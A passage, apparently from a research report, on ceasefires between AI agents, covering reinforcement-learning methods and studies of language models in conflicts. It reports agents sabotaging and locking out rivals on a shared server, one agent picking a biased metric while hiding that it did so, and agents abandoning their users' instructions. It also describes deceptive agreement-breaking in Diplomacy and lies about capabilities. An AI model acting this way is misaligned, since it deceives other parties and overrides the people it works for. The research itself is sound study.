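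Monitoring may achieve little if nobody acts on the results. The Minsk agreements were meant to end the fighting that began in eastern Ukraine in 2014. Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* that the international monitors had no mandate to say who was responsible for a violation. The agreements also had no procedure for judging incidents, no penalties and no way to revise terms that weren't working. They also failed because they left Russia's main reasons for intervening unaddressed, which gave it little incentive to comply.

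### What an agent needs during a truce

The simplest protection is to keep the two sides apart. The database and simulation programs could leave 4 gigabytes of memory unused between their shares, so a sudden rise in one program's demand doesn't take memory from the other. The administrator could also remove each program's permission to delete the other's jobs. Like a demilitarized zone, these measures prevent accidents and make a deliberate attack easier to recognize.

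The programs also need a shared log that neither can edit. Unlike a soldier under fire, who knows that somebody is shooting, a program may detect only that a job has ended. The operating system can record which process ended the job, when, and who started that process. Charap and colleagues recommend that monitors in Ukraine have their own sensors instead of relying on either side's information, and that the agreement treat interference with those sensors as a violation. Tampering with the log should also count as a violation. With a shared log, two programs can use contrite tit-for-tat because they will rarely disagree about who attacked first.

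When the log is unclear, an agent can still estimate whether it has been attacked. Suppose a job fails in 2% of hours if the truce is holding and in 50% of hours if the opponent has broken it, and the agent initially puts the chance of a broken truce at 5%. One failed job raises that estimate to 57%, and a second in the following hour raises it to 97%. Waiting for the second failure greatly reduces the risk of punishing an innocent opponent, as the players in the experiment seemed to realize. The two failures must have separate causes, so if a single restart kills ten jobs, the agent should count that as one event.

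An agent that has attacked by mistake should be able to say so at once and repair the damage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if agent A attacks agent B by accident, A gains 2 points and B loses 3. If A admits the mistake and gives B 3 points, B has lost nothing and A ends up with 2 points instead of the 3 it would have had from peace. A deceiver therefore can't gain by disguising attacks as accidents. The two agents also lose less through repayment than through retaliation, since the accident leaves them 1 point worse off in total instead of 2 under contrite tit-for-tat.

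But an agent must lose less by admitting an attack than by hiding it. An agent that admits an attack loses 3. If the log exposes half of all hidden attacks, the penalty for a hidden attack must be more than 6, so that an agent that hides one loses more than 3 on average. The agents could take the penalty from the deposits described earlier. Repayment works for lost computing time or files with backups, but not for customer records that the opponent has already copied.

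If an agent has to retaliate, it should do slightly less damage than it has suffered. *Understanding Ceasefires* describes Claudia Wiehler's argument, based on two ceasefires in the Philippines, that retaliation should be strong enough to prevent exploitation without destabilizing the truce. Mistaken or excessive retaliation can escalate the violence.

Small overestimates of damage can make retaliation escalate after an accident. Suppose each agent overestimates the damage it has suffered by 20% and replies with what it believes is equal force. Each reply is then 1.2 times as heavy as the last, and the tenth is about six times as heavy as the original accident. If the agents instead aim for three-quarters of the damage they estimate, each reply is 0.9 times as heavy as the last and the exchange dies down. The threat still deters attacks. If an attack gains the attacker 2 units and does 3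 units of damage, even a victim that estimates the damage correctly will do 2.25 units of damage in reply, which is more than the attacker gained.

Finally, the agreement should state what ends the truce, so that neither agent has to decide in the middle of an incident. Charap and colleagues suggest conditions, such as repeated noncompliance, that would automatically start a renegotiation. For programs, the condition could be a number of unexplained violations within an hour. If honest accidents happen independently and average one an hour, starting talks at the fourth violation would trigger them by mistake about once every two days. Waiting for the sixth would reduce this to about once every 70 days, but would let a dishonest agent commit five violations an hour.

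A count doesn't protect an agent from an attack that would leave it unable to respond. The agreement should let either side defend itself immediately against an attempt to lock it out of the server, even if that is the first violation. For lesser violations, an agent that wants to leave the truce should have to give notice, for example five minutes, during which its opponent can prepare its defenses and ask the administrator to check the log.

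## Training agents by reinforcement learning to make and keep peace

People wrote most of the previous section's rules for retaliation and forgiveness, deciding in advance what counts as an attack and how long to punish it. Agents could also learn such rules by reinforcement learning, which would help in contests too complicated for hand-written rules, but ordinary training usually teaches them to keep fighting.

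### Why ordinary training produces fighters

In a zero-sum game, no truce can benefit both sides, so self-play never rewards an agent for making one, even if the agent becomes the best player in the world.

Agents that learn independently in a mixed-motive game tend not to reach a truce, even though they would benefit from one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, attacking always brings more reward against an opponent that doesn't retaliate, so each update makes both agents attack a little more often. Retaliation would change this, but untrained agents don't retaliate reliably, so neither learns that attacking can reduce its later rewards.

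*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls an agent like this a naive learner because it treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. In the paper's version of the game, each agent gets −1 per round if both stop and −2 if both fight. At the end of training, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round across 50 runs, which means they fought in almost every round.

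Agents can also learn to fight when they aren't directly rewarded for it. In Gathering, a game from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), two agents earned 1 point for each apple they collected. Each could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earned no points, but removing it left all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often if apples grew back slowly or if removal lasted longer. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful.

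Patience made these agents more aggressive, although it makes peace easier to keep in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. This is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later, while the shooter collects apples alone. Larger neural networks also fought more, because aiming a beam is harder to learn than picking up apples. In a second game, where two wolves received more reward by hunting together, larger networks cooperated more. The networks were tiny by current standards, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest, but it suggests that greater ability helps agents learn whichever is harder, fighting or cooperating.

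### Accounting for how the opponent learns

A naive learner ignores how its own conduct affects what its opponent will learn. In the earlier example of generous tit-for-tat, a very patient opponent, B, gained by attacking if the agent, A, forgave more than a third of attacks. B's next update will therefore make it attack more if A forgives half of its attacks, and less if A forgives only a fifth. A benefits from retaliating more often, but only because this changes what B learns.

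Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, includes this effect. It was the first method for what researchers call opponent shaping, which means influencing how another agent learns. A LOLA agent works out its update in three steps:

1. It predicts B's next update, assuming that B is a naive learner.
2. It estimates its own expected reward after that update.
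3. It changes its own policy in the direction that raises this future reward most.

If θ₁ and θ₂ are numbers that determine A's and B's policies, and V₁ and V₂ are their expected rewards, A changes θ₁ by

δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

where δ and η are the sizes of A's and B's learning steps. The first term is the ordinary update. The second multiplies how much A gains when B's policy shifts by how much A's policy affects the direction in which B learns. Real policies have many parameters, but the formula has the same form.

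Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 for unbroken peace, and usually learned tit-for-tat. An agent scored better with LOLA whichever method its opponent used. Against a naive learner, it averaged −1.28 with LOLA and about −1.99 as a naive learner itself. Against a LOLA agent, the averages were −1.06 and −1.54. In the game of Coins described earlier, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own color, compared with about 50% expected for an agent that ignored color. The share fell to about 60% when LOLA agents had to infer the opponent's policy from its behavior instead of reading its parameters.

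LOLA's main assumption is that the other side is a naive learner, which is false when both sides use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because each assumes that it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. LOLA also needs too much computation for language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that square is about 5 × 10¹⁹.

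### Advantage Alignment

A later method, Advantage Alignment, influences the opponent without predicting its updates. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derive the method by assuming that each agent learns to maximize its own reward and chooses an action more often when it expects more reward from that action.

The method relies on a standard quantity called the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward an agent can expect after the action than it could expect on average in that situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces A's advantage at time t, written aₜ, with

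uₜ = aₜ + βγ · Sₜ · bₜ

where bₜ is B's advantage from what happened at time t, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the extra term. Sₜ adds up A's earlier advantages and gives recent ones more weight:

Sₜ = γ·aₜ₋₁ + γ²·aₜ₋₂ + …

If the contest has been going well for A, Sₜ is positive, and training favors actions that also help B. If it has been going badly, Sₜ is negative, and training favors actions that hurt B.

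For example, let β be 1 and γ be 0.9, and suppose an attack has an advantage of 1 for A and −2 for B. If A's advantage was 1 two steps ago and 2 one step ago, then Sₜ is 2.61 and uₜ is 1 − 4.70 = −3.70, so training makes the attack less likely. If those past advantages were −1 and −2 instead, uₜ is 5.70, and training makes the attack much more likely. Ordinary training would use a value of 1 in both cases. The agent thus learns to reciprocate help and harm, although nobody has told it which actions are hostile. The sum measures how well A has done, regardless of who was responsible, so accidents add noise to it.

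In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Duque and colleagues' agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. The team also tested the method in a game where seven agents share an orchard and apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Five copies of the best of ten trained agents played alongside two exploiters. The five copies scored an average of 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best competing method and 0 for random play. In a sample bargaining game, two agents opened with greedy bids and gradually began to cooperate, which is the closest of these results to a ceasefire.

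Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term has no effect on agents already in equilibrium. Permanent fighting is an equilibrium, so Advantage Alignment can steer two agents away from war while they are still learning, but it does not move them toward peace once both have settled into war.

### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models start with an advantage over the small networks in these experiments, because they have read a great deal about cooperation before any such training begins. Piche and colleagues tested whether that is enough. They trained models in three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

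- **The Prisoner's Dilemma**, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers called the moves A and B and left out the game's name, so that models could not simply recall what they had read about it.
- **Split No-Comm**, where the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values. The players claim items at the same time, and if they claim too many of one kind, the game divides it in proportion to the claims.
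- **Trust-and-Split**, where the players divide ten coins after exchanging one message each. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players must tell each other their hands to find out who values the coins more, and they can lie. The game reveals both hands after each round.

In Trust-and-Split, two players who both claim all ten coins get five each, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins less claims none, the other gets 100, and the average rises to 50. Each player values the coins more about half the time, so both gain in the long run if whoever values them less gives way.

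Ordinary training, in which each agent maximized its own reward, led models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to play greedily in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they all cooperated some of the time at first, then stopped. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to report their hands honestly but still claim all the coins.

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, with two additions, to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The agent played half of its games against earlier versions of itself. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers also compared each game's result with those of other games that had the same random events. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

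| How the agent was trained | Against a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent got |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| On the sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| With Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of both rewards did best with each other but were easy to exploit. Advantage Alignment agents did somewhat less well with each other, but a greedy opponent could exploit them only slightly. The same held in Split No-Comm, where Advantage Alignment agents earned 109.8 with a copy of themselves, about 86% of the maximum, while greedy pairs earned 82.5. Against a greedy opponent, they earned 82.0 and the opponent earned 86.5. An agent that always cooperated earned 68.3 against a greedy opponent, which earned 141.7.

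These agents took advantage of opponents that cooperated unconditionally, earning 44.9 to the opponents' 37.1 in Trust-and-Split and 134 to 102.7 in Split No-Comm. An opponent that never retaliates could therefore expect them to keep a truce only partly.

A harder test is to freeze an agent and train a new one to get as much as possible out of it. The much smaller Qwen model, trained this way against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort, began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. For example, Qwen said that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Newer models, or the same one with more reasoning, may be harder to fool. A new agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent found no such trick and learned to cooperate. In one sample game, the Advantage Alignment agent answered a greedy claim with one of its own and went back to sharing once its opponent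 did.

Piche and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn. Without the Advantage Alignment term, the agents ended up playing greedily in every run. Without earlier versions as opponents, the score in Split No-Comm fell from 111 to 83, the same score as greedy play. Without the comparison between similar games, the score in Trust-and-Split fell from 41 to 27. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the other two games.

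The method is unreliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, so a developer would usually get an agent better than the table's average and sometimes one much worse. All three runs with another model, Olmo3, broke down and produced garbled text, although the researchers had not adjusted the settings for it. Training also requires the opponent's rewards. A developer who trains both sides has these, but an enemy would not supply them.

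### Learning from one's own reward

An agent can estimate its opponent's rewards by valuing outcomes as if it were in the opponent's position. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method based on this idea. The agent learns to predict how its opponent will respond to each action. It then values the result twice with the same learned function, once from its own position and once with the positions swapped.

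Suppose A predicts that B will stop. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, stopping is worth 3 to A and, with positions swapped, 3 to B, while attacking is worth 5 to A and 0 to B. Adding the two values favors stopping, 6 to 5, and produces a cooperative policy. Subtracting B's value from A's favors attacking, 5 to 0, and produces an adversarial policy. The agent learns both policies at once and switches between them based on a running total of its opponent's conduct, much as approximate Markov tit-for-tat does.

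Morri and colleagues tested the method in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games. A single agent that used it could lead standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have ended up fighting, even if both sides were still learning. The method handles only two agents, and both must have the same actions and a similar ranking of outcomes. The database and simulation programs might not qualify, because a database that loses its memory for a minute may lose customers, while a simulation may just finish later. Each program would then misjudge the other by applying its own ranking of outcomes to the other's situation.

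### The same methods can exploit

An agent that can shape how its opponent learns can also train that opponent to accept bad terms. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted an earlier shaping method to language models as ShapeLLM. They used the Gemma 2 model with about 2 billion parameters.

In ShapeLLM, two agents play a series of five games, each 20 rounds long. One agent, a naive learner, updates its policy after every game. The other, the shaper, updates only after the whole series, to maximize its total reward, so it can benefit from sacrifices that change its opponent's later behavior. The shaper does not need the opponent's parameters. Its instructions contain only the latest moves and a count of how often each outcome has occurred.

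| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent ended up far worse off than if both had defected throughout. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further until the shaper took nearly everything. An agent that learns during a truce could gradually surrender in this way without deciding to.

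The same method led to peace when the shaper's reward favored it. In the stag hunt, where neither side wants to attack a peaceful opponent, both agents reached the best outcome. In the last version in the table, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation without changing its opponent's payoffs, and the opponent learned to cooperate. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs did not work, because the shaper then cooperated while its opponent attacked. These results come from one small model choosing between two moves, so it remains unclear how shaping would work between agents that can talk.

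An agent with frozen parameters can still adapt to its opponent within a game if it reads the record of that game, and the opponent can exploit this adaptation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this at Google in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using small models that learned to predict sequences of moves. They trained one model to find the best reply to many different opponents, then froze it. A new agent then learned to extort the frozen model, pushing it into cooperation on unequal terms.

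When Weis and colleagues had two such extorters play each other, each pressured the other into cooperating more, and further training strengthened this effect until both cooperated. Peace between learning agents may therefore depend on each being able to put pressure on the other, as in deterrence between states.

### Copies and strangers

Weis and colleagues found that whether agents learned to cooperate depended on their training opponents. Their agents played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, half against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random. Each fixed strategy set the probability of cooperating on the first move and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced. With this mix of opponents, agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to cooperate with each other.

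Agents that trained only against another learning agent ended up fighting, and so did agents that were told in advance what kind of opponent they faced. Neither group had to work out an opponent's strategy from its moves, and without that skill the agents did not put each other under the pressure that led to cooperation.

Agents that learn to make peace by playing against copies of themselves may still fail to make peace with strangers, because copies share habits that other agents don't know. Suppose there are ten equally good ways to propose a truce, such as releasing some memory or pausing a certain script. Two copies will always settle on the same one, but two agents that different companies trained separately would match only one time in ten if each way were equally likely. Self-play doesn't penalize an odd choice, because the other player makes the same choice.

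Agents trained against copies of themselves can also clash over punishment. Suppose A learned that an accidental attack deserves one round of retaliation, while B learned that it deserves two. If A attacks B by mistake, A accepts the first round of retaliation but treats the second as a new attack and responds. The fighting resumes, even though each agent would have kept peace with a copy of itself.

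There is little evidence on how these agents play with strangers. Piche and colleagues always matched agents from training runs with the same number, so an Advantage Alignment agent's score against its own kind came from playing a copy of itself. Duque and colleagues tested their agents in Coins against agents trained by other methods, but players in that game cannot send messages, which leaves less room for misunderstanding. Playing against earlier versions helps with variety, as the Split No-Comm result shows, but an agent's earlier versions may share many of its habits. A published format for offers, like the signed one described earlier, would remove some of the guesswork between strangers, but it would not settle disagreements about how long to punish.

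### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

Researchers have tested deception most thoroughly in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and need temporary allies to win. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took agents trained on human games and by reinforcement learning, and gave them a procedure for making agreements. In one type of agreement, a peace contract, two players agreed not to attack each other's territory in the next turn. Another type fixed both players' exact moves. The researchers then varied how agents treated their promises.

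| Agent | What it does with agreements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline negotiator | Always keeps them | Won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not communicate |
| Conditional deviator | Breaks them whenever it expects to gain | Won two to three times as often as baseline negotiators |
| Binary negotiator | Keeps them and stops dealing with anyone who breaks one | Greatly reduced the deviators' advantage |
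| Sanctioning agent | Keeps them and tries to make anyone who breaks one lose | Beat the deviators when most players were sanctioning agents |

The figure of 2.5 applies to agreements on exact moves. With peace contracts, negotiators won at most 56% more often than agents that could not communicate, so agreeing not to attack helped them less than agreeing on exact moves.

When another player breaks an agreement, a sanctioning agent switches its goal for the rest of the game to maximizing its own chance of winning minus the offender's chance. This deters violations well but makes later peace harder to reach, because it leaves fewer deals that both sides would accept.

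Kramár and colleagues then tuned a deviator to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents. It kept its agreements until breaking one offered a large immediate gain and the other players were too weak to retaliate. It honored at least 99.7% of its agreements and won only 1.0 to 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents. With peace contracts, it typically broke its first agreement around turn 82, in games that lasted 101 turns on average. It won about 53% of the games in which it broke one.

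Sanctions therefore made agents honest for most of the game, but betrayal remained a danger at the end. An opponent that has kept 998 of its last 1,000 promises may still attack when it can win by doing so, and its good record is little help in predicting this. Sanctions are also not quite stable, because punishing others puts the punisher at a disadvantage. Agents that kept learning might stop punishing, and they would then gain by breaking agreements again.

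### What cooperation under pressure has meant

Across these experiments, "cooperation under adversarial pressure" means roughly that an agent does well with cooperative partners, loses little to a greedy opponent, and leaves an opponent that trains against it with no better option than to cooperate. Piche and colleagues' agents met this standard in most training runs.

A ceasefire requires more than these games tested, so an agent could do well in them and still fail to end a fight that was already under way. In nearly all of them, the agents started fresh instead of in the middle of a war, and the victim of an attack lost points but was never locked out for good. No agent had to find and stop its own scripts. Only the Diplomacy agents faced opponents that would keep a promise for a long time so they could break it at the best moment, and the Diplomacy agents followed rules that the researchers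 had written.

### A proposed training mix

The following mix is a proposal that builds on these results. It has not been tested, and the shares are only a starting point.

| Opponent | How it behaves | Share of games | What the agent should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Offers a truce, keeps it and retaliates if attacked | 30% | To accept and keep a truce |
| Deceptive | Keeps a truce until an attack would pay | 20% | To limit what a betrayal could cost |
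| Error-prone | Means to keep a truce but attacks by accident in 1–5% of rounds and misses some messages | 20% | To forgive, and to repair its own mistakes |
| Relentless | Never stops fighting | 10% | To defend itself without giving in |
| Learning | Adapts during training; includes earlier versions of the agent | 20% | To make peace its opponent's best choice |

The agent learns how far to trust an offer from the shares of each type of opponent. If the sincere, deceptive and error-prone opponents make equally many offers, about 71% of those offers are honest. An agent that would lose 60 from a trick and gain 20 from real peace needs 75% of offers to be honest to break even, so if it couldn't tell the opponents apart, it would learn to refuse every offer. If the share of deceptive opponents fell to 10%, about 83% of offers would be honest, and the agent would learn to accept them all. The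 developer should therefore vary the shares during training and never label the opponents, so that the agent has to judge each one by its conduct.

At least half the games should begin in the middle of a fight, with damage on both sides and scripts still running. The reward should count the principal's gains and the losses from the fighting, because an agent scored on its lead over the opponent has no reason to stop. Games should end at unpredictable times, since an agent that knows which round is last has an incentive to attack in it. The deceptive opponents should keep learning too, or the agent will learn to spot only one kind of trick.

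To prepare the agent for opponents it hasn't met, the developer could train several groups of them separately, each with its own signals and way of punishing, and hold back one group for the final test. Some attacks in training should also do permanent damage, so that the agent learns when forgiving is too dangerous.

A developer should train several agents and test each one, since a quarter of Piche and colleagues' Trust-and-Split training runs produced greedy agents. The final test should include a new opponent trained solely to exploit the finished agent. GPT-OSS-120B's tendency to accept that scissors beat rock was discovered only when another model was rewarded for finding it.

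## What language-model agents do when they can stop fighting

Instead of training agents to make peace, researchers in four studies published in 2026 put general-purpose language models in conflicts and observed whether they stopped fighting. Agents made a truce in nearly every run of one experiment and never made a concession in another.

Earlier models gave little reason for optimism. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2023), Akata and colleagues found that if GPT-4's opponent defected once in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 defected in every later round. In *Escalation risks from language models in military and diplomatic decision-making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified simulations of international conflict. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

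### Truces on a shared server

In the server experiment mentioned earlier, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model the job of rewriting one web service in another programming language. Each copy was assigned a different language, so at most one could succeed. The copies worked from separate machines on a fourth machine that held the service, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

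All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They damaged one another's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised their programs as a rival's. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups, which correspond only roughly to the terms used for wars:

| Ending | What happened | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | Victory |
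| Passivity | All agents but one refused to go on | Surrender |
| Truce | All agents agreed to stand down or on some other solution | A ceasefire or a settlement |
| Not settled | The conflict outlasted the four hours | Continued fighting |

With the model Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or did not end, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

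Truces formed when agents recognized that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. The agents wrote to each other in the project's files and the notes attached to code changes. Many apologized, removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and admitted that it had behaved badly itself.

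In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the truce came after one agent had locked the others out and later reversed the takeover. The 98% therefore includes episodes in which agents used force. These reversals are hard to explain by self-interest, because an agent that controls the server can finish its own task without letting its rivals back in. The agents may have given weight to what the other agents' users wanted. One Mythos Preview agent, while considering whether to revoke the others' access, called the idea "potentially harmful to real colleagues."

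In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents went beyond a ceasefire and settled the dispute themselves. They agreed to measure how well the service ran in each language and give it to the winner. The Rust agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping." Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents abandoned their users' instructions and handed over the service. This ended the fighting, but the agents had given away claims that belonged to their users. If they had instead paused and asked, as an earlier section recommends, the users could still have chosen the language.

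The experiment did not include an agent that wanted a truce only so it could attack later. Anthropic did test the related skill of detecting lies. In one task, agents chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the liar lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. But the agents could catch the liar because its reports contradicted those of the honest scouts, and an agent offered a false truce may have no such evidence until the attack.

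We also don't know why the newer models make truces. A LessWrong post about the Anthropic study notes that the behavior might have emerged by itself or that Anthropic might have trained its models to cooperate. If it comes from training, agents from other developers may not share it.

### A game in which peace scores badly

In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 matches of a two-player strategy game that included a formal ceasefire. Each player sees only part of the map, and can take up to three actions and send a message each turn. A player wins by destroying the enemy base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. To launch the bomb, a player needs a missile silo, 25 units of uranium and the location of the enemy base. Players can't see each other's uranium.

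They could also make three kinds of binding offer, and nearly always turned them down:

| Offer | Effect if the opponent accepts | Offers made | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire | Neither side can attack for three turns, but either can launch the bomb at a cost of 6 extra uranium | 46 | 3 |
| Peace | The match ends at once in a draw | 14 | 1 |
| Ultimatum | The side that accepts loses but gets half a point | 59 | 3 |

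The scoring explains much of this. A win was worth 3 points, a draw 1 and an ordinary defeat 0, so the two sides got 2 points in total from peace and 3 from a fight to the finish. A player gains from a draw only if its chance of winning is below one third, but then its opponent's chance is above two thirds and the opponent should refuse. If both sides judge the odds correctly, they can't both gain from a draw. Both would have scored 0 if they had launched the bomb in the same turn, but this never happened.

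In the one match that ended in peace, DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 uranium and a working silo, and offered a draw. It actually had 24, while GLM 5.2 had 11. GLM 5.2 replied that a draw was better than mutual destruction. Accepting made sense for GLM 5.2, which was probably about to lose. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro gave something up, because it needed just one more unit of uranium to launch.

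A ceasefire was also risky because only tanks can destroy a silo or a uranium mine, and it stops them for three turns while the opponent finishes its silo and collects uranium. The surcharge of 6 uranium ends with the ceasefire, so it delays a launch by three turns at most. Under the acceptance rule given earlier, a player should refuse a pause that would move the odds this far against it. The winner gets 3 points and the loser nothing, so a ceasefire that improves one side's chances worsens the other's by the same amount. The 43 refusals are therefore easier to explain than the 3 acceptances.

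Ricci suggests that the models rarely accepted a ceasefire because they sensed the danger of a nuclear launch during one. The prompt could also explain why they rarely accepted. It opened by telling each model to destroy the enemy base, and it mentioned peace only as a way to force a draw. Ricci acknowledges that this wording encouraged the models to play for a win.

The messages also gave opponents little reason for trust. In the last four turns of a match, 28% of the loser's messages and 27% of the winner's contained threats or boasts, so an opponent could learn almost nothing from them about who was ahead. When players built a silo, they mentioned anything nuclear only 14% of the time, and 36% of the time they sent a calm message about something like their economy. Ricci counted these messages by searching for keywords and could not tell whether the players were hiding the silo or just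 didn't mention it.

The evidence is also limited. Each model played 3 to 15 matches, against different opponents, and the rules changed several times while Ricci was collecting the data.

### Nuclear crises without concessions

Agents in another simulation had eight ways to make a concession and never used any of them. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

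The models chose from 30 actions, which the game described in words without giving their numerical values. Eight of the actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one of these was to cease military activities and propose a ceasefire. No model chose any of the eight in 329 turns. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

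Payne suggests two explanations. Training may leave models able to learn to escalate but not to capitulate, or the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. A side won by building a large enough lead or by holding more territory at the end. A leader who conceded while the other side fought would lose territory, and a truce would have kept whoever was ahead in the lead. A leader could propose a ceasefire, but the game gave the other side no way to accept it and bind both to stop. The scenarios also warned that backing down would bring disasters such as the loss of allies. Models that followed these instructions had little reason to concede, whatever their training.

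The models came closest to peace in a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. It lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went further than hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. But the two sides never agreed to stop, and one slowly lost territory throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 finished its game against itself in seven turns and used nuclear weapons in the fourth.

Threats were not much better at ending the fighting. Payne counted 285 statements of the form "if you do this, we will do that." The other side took a less aggressive action in the next turn after only 27% of them.

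### Signals, deadlines and accidents

Each leader chose a signal and an action separately, so Payne could measure how often the models did what they had announced. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4's 72% and Gemini 3 Flash's 50%. When their actions didn't match, GPT-5.2 was usually less aggressive than it had announced, and Claude Sonnet 4 was usually more aggressive.

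Claude Sonnet 4 signaled its actions most accurately when little was at stake. Its mildest actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Only 27% of its mid-level actions, which included nuclear threats, matched its signals, and 70% were more aggressive than it had signaled. An opponent that learned to trust its signals in a minor dispute would therefore have been badly prepared for a serious one.

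An opponent can't use these figures to judge how far to trust a mild signal, because they group turns by Claude Sonnet 4's actions, not its signals. Suppose that 80% of its actions were mild and 20% were mid-level, and that whenever a mid-level action exceeded its signal, the signal had been mild. About one mild signal in six would then come before a mid-level attack, far below 70%. An agent that keeps records of its opponent should therefore sort them by signal.

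Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than the other models'. Some scenarios had no deadline apart from the 40-turn limit, while in others the game ended after 12 to 20 turns and the side with more territory won. The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model. The action level is the average on a scale where all-out conventional war is 100 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

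| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action level, without and with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 and 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 and 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 and 180 |

In one game, GPT-5.2 was restrained for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign just before the deadline. Gemini 3 Flash had predicted a conventional attack. The late attack resembles defection in a known last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Chupilkin's security-dilemma experiment gave a similar result in a simpler game. The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories, such as an imminent first strike or the overthrow of the government, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

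The result matters for agents that make short, renewable promises, as an earlier section suggests. An agent that keeps an open-ended truce may still attack when a fixed-term one is about to expire, so both sides should agree on a renewal well before then.

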